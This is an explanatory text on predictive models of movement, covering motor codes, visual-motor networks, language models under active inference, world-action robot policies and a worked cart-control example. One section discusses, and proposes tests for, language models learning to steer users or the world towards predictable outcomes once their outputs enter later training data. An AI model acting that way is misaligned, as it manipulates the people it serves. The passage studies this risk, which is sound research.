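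If someone moves the toe, the active code's prediction fails, and the brain switches to a code that starts from the toe's actual position. This would produce persistence without any part of the brain subtracting the toe's position from a target. But several codes may start from that position, some for wiggling the toe and others for curling it, so something has to select one that continues the original movement. In Byrnes's account, a higher-level model such as "I am putting on my sock" calls up different toe movements as needed. That model's prediction can serve as the target as long as it outlasts the predictions about the toe. The brain can discard higher-level models too, and the account does not specify how much contrary evidence this takes.

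A prediction of movement doesn't always come with a command to move. Byrnes thinks some codes predict a wiggling toe without sending any command, for example while a masseuse is moving the toe. A tester who finds an expectation of movement inside a network therefore can't assume that the network will cause the movement.

Byrnes describes Ian Waterman, who lost his sense of body position at 19 and taught himself to move again by watching his limbs. If the room went dark while he was standing, he collapsed. Byrnes takes Waterman's recovery as evidence that the brain learns the links between predictions and commands. The collapse resembles the result of a test that cuts off feedback, and it shows that his control depended on sight. The monkeys without feeling in their arms could move them without seeing them, but muscle mechanics can settle an arm into position far more easily than they can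 keep a whole body upright.

### Two networks that write letters

Annabi, Pitti and Quoy (2021), in *Bidirectional Interaction between Visual and Motor Generative Models*, built a system in which predictions of sensation and action can correct each other. A visual network learned to predict the positions of a pen as it writes a letter, and a motor network of the same design learned to produce the angles of a simulated arm's three joints.

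A forward model, f, works out where the pen would be for a given set of joint angles, m. If this differs from the position o that the visual network predicts, the system adjusts the angles to reduce the difference:

m* = m − α∇‖f(m) − o‖²

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change in the angles would increase the squared distance fastest, so the correction subtracts the gradient to reduce that distance. The constant α sets the size of the correction. The system used the same correction to train the motor network, so the network never needed recordings of the correct joint angles.

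After training, Annabi and colleagues added random noise to the motor network's output from the tenth time step onwards. The arm drifted away from the letter without correction, while correction kept the pen closer to it. They also enlarged, shrank or rotated the predicted letter, and the corrected arm followed the new shape better than the uncorrected one. It had more trouble with enlarged letters because the motor network had only learned movements of limited size.

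In these experiments, the prediction error, which is the difference between two predictions, is also an error signal. The system moves the arm to match the visual prediction and doesn't adjust the visual prediction to match the arm, so the visual prediction works as a moving reference value. The researchers used the arm's exact geometry as the forward model. This gave the system an unusual advantage, because it could calculate exactly where the noise had put the pen, which a robot with a learned forward model could not.

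They then reversed the roles of the same two networks. They damaged the visual network by adding noise to its weights, and used the motor network's predictions as the reference for correcting it. The visual predictions improved.

The architecture is therefore close to symmetric, but in each experiment the researchers chose by hand which network would correct the other. They did not run both corrections at once with conflicting predictions. They suggest that future systems could let the more certain network lead. A tester would then have to disturb each network in turn and measure which one follows, and the result might change as the networks become more or less certain.

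### Language models and the results of their actions

A language model predicts its own words and the user's words in the same way, so it is a natural candidate for a symmetric model. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that language models already fit active inference in most respects. Their outputs affect the world when people follow the models' plans, software acts on their text, or their writing appears on web pages. According to the paper, the models mainly lacked a tight loop for perceiving the effects of their actions. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and the effects of the previous model's actions mostly did not reach the new one.

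Kulveit and colleagues list three ways to close the loop between a model's outputs and later inputs. From slowest to fastest, a model's published text could enter the next model's training data, developers could fine-tune later versions on user conversations, or the model could learn continuously from its own outputs and the replies. The researchers consider reading web search results, or learning from the text in the model's context, a minimal version of the loop. They expect tighter loops to make models more agent-like, until the models begin to change the world to match their predictions.

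Agents that use tools now see the immediate results of their actions, such as a failure message or a new screen, but they don't always use this feedback well. In the tests by Ye and by Bang and colleagues, some agents recovered much better once the researchers told them how to respond. These agents already had the feedback, so they must have been limited by how they used it.

The short loop also differs from the loop behind Kulveit and colleagues' prediction. A model trained on fixed text can reduce its training loss only by improving its predictions, because its outputs can't change the text. Once its outputs influence later training data, computations that make the world more predictable can also reduce the loss. Researchers could test for this by training one copy of a model on fixed text and another on text that its outputs help to produce, then checking whether the second copy steers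 conversations towards predictable replies more than its task requires. Reinforcement learning would confound the result, because reward can also train a model to influence its surroundings.

Kulveit and colleagues also point out that a model's output becomes part of its input without being marked as output. They recommend separating the two, which is also a remedy for self-delusion.

### World-action models on perturbed tasks

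In robotics, the closest systems are world-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that these predict future observations and actions together, whereas most vision-language-action models take in only the current images, the instruction and the robot's state. Comparing the scores of two published models doesn't show whether predicting future observations helps, because the models usually also differ in pretraining.

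*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these factors. It compares versions of two world-action models, FastWAM and ImageWAM, keeping each model's architecture and robot data the same while changing what it is trained to predict. Some versions predict actions alone, which in effect makes them vision-language-action models. Others also generate future images or, to reduce computation, predict *features*, which are compact numerical summaries that another network produces from images. The paper repeats part of this comparison with Qwen3.5-2B, a model pretrained on images and text. The table gives success rates in per cent on the same 1,506 disturbed tasks from LIBERO-Plus.

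| Added to training on actions | FastWAM | ImageWAM | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.6 | 61.4 | 77.0 |
| Generating future images | 55.3 | 65.3 | not tested |
| Predicting features of the current image | 44.6 | 69.7 | not tested |
| Predicting features of future images | 55.6 | 80.0 | 81.1 |

Predicting the future helped in every case. With this many tasks, sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3.5 points, though retraining might change the scores by more. For FastWAM, predicting features of the current image brought no benefit, so the gain depended on predicting the future. For ImageWAM, predicting features of the current image accounted for 8 points of an improvement of nearly 19, so part of the gain came from having an additional visual task.

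Predicting future features helped FastWAM even when a network with random weights computed them from future images. With these features, it succeeded in 58.6% of tasks. It did best, at 64.5%, with features from a simple image compressor. The benefit is therefore unlikely to come mainly from knowledge stored in the network that supplies the features.

Pretraining also made a large difference. On the standard LIBERO tasks, a FastWAM policy with a pretrained visual network succeeded about 97.5% of the time. When the visual network started from random weights, success fell to 71.2% or 84.4%, depending on which features it had to predict. The type of pretraining mattered much less. When both models predicted future features, Qwen3.5-2B scored only about one point higher on the disturbed tasks than ImageWAM, which started from an image generator. Pretraining and future prediction both contribute,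 so a world-action model's lead over another model could come from either.

The total scores again don't show which disturbances the models can handle. Replacing image generation with the best feature prediction raised FastWAM's success from 50.3% to 68.0% with a new arm pose and from 67.3% to 81.4% with a changed layout. These two categories are the most likely to need a new route. The same change helped ImageWAM most with a moved camera, where success rose from 57.9% to 83.8%, and with image noise, where it rose from 68.6% to 91.9%. ImageWAM's success with a new arm pose fell from 54.8% to 49.2%, but this drop could be due to chance because each category has only about 200 tasks. The change therefore made FastWAM more equifinal but mainly made ImageWAM better at coping with altered images.

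None of these policies predicts future images while controlling the robot. Yu and colleagues discard the feature-predicting part after training, and FastWAM and ImageWAM skip image generation when acting. The gains therefore come from how learning to predict changed the network's weights, not from comparing predicted images with real ones during control. Because each policy outputs only actions while it runs, these experiments do not test a symmetric sensorimotor model in operation.

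These results also leave open how much recovery depends on fresh observations, because Yu and colleagues did not vary how each policy acted. Kadam and Parsa note that most recent robot policies predict a chunk of several actions at once. Suppose the cart plans four moves from position 0: 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. After the first move, the tester pushes it from 5 back to 2. The cart completes the other three moves without taking a new reading and reaches about 6.4. It then takes a reading, and the next four moves bring it to about 9.8. The cart follows a fixed plan within each chunk and corrects for disturbances only when it starts a new one.

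A tester can measure how much fresh observations contribute to recovery by applying the same pushes to both kinds of model with shorter and longer action chunks. If a world-action model still generates images while acting, the tester can also feed it either the real image after a push or the image it had predicted. If it recovers equally well with both, something other than the new image must be guiding the recovery.

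### When a prediction works as a reference value

A small extension of the cart shows why active inference and ordinary control are so hard to tell apart. The cart is at x and has an expectation m about its position. It also has a fixed prior prediction, g = 10, which no evidence can change. The system tries to reduce the total mismatch

F = ½(x − m)² + ½(m − g)²

It can do this in two ways. Changing the expectation reduces F most when m is halfway between x and 10. Moving the cart towards m also reduces F, so let the move be u = m − x. Putting the two together gives

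u = (x + 10)/2 − x = 0.5(10 − x)

The system makes the same move as the cart's original controller at every position, so no push, load or new starting point can distinguish the two. At position 4, for example, the system predicts that it will be at 7 and moves 3, as the controller does. Baltieri and Buckley made this connection in 2019 by deriving a standard engineering controller from active inference.

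A prediction that stays fixed against the evidence therefore works as a reference value. The cart whose expectation shifted with the evidence drifted permanently because it had no fixed g behind that expectation. In the new system, m also shifts after a push, moving halfway to the cart's position, but the cart still returns to 10. If a tester finds that an expectation inside a network shifts with the evidence, there may still be a more stable prediction behind it.

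The remaining differences concern what can change the prediction. One possible test is to give the agent evidence without disturbing it. If a model has learned that carts in a red-lit room stop at 4, switching on a red light might move its prediction from 10 to 4. A controller with a built-in reference value of 10 would ignore the light. But a controller that had learned to read its target from the light would respond as the model does, so the cues must indicate what usually happens, not what the agent is supposed to do.

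Another possibility is to make the sensor less reliable. Active inference weights each mismatch by its precision, which is higher when the source is more reliable. If the sensor has precision a and the prior prediction has precision b, the cart's move becomes

u = [ab / (a + b)] × (10 − x)

With both precisions at 1, the multiplier is 0.5. If the system learns that the sensor is noisy and lowers a to 1/3, the multiplier falls to 0.25 and the cart returns more slowly. The plain controller keeps its multiplier of 0.5. Engineers can also build controllers that respond less strongly to noisy readings, so a slower return shows that the agent takes uncertainty into account but doesn't prove that its target is a prediction.

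The most direct test of symmetry is to compare several predictions in the same agent. In a fully symmetric model, equally reliable evidence should shift all the predictions to a similar degree, including those about the cup, the arm and the next action. If the prediction about the cup hardly changes while the others follow the evidence, it is functioning as a target. This is easier to check in world-action models that generate images while acting, because the tester can see what they predict. Suppose the tester holds the cup down so that the arm can't lift it. If the predicted images keep showing the cup on the coaster and the arm keeps pulling, the prediction has not changed in response to the evidence. The prediction has changed if the images soon show the cup staying where it is and the arm stops pulling.
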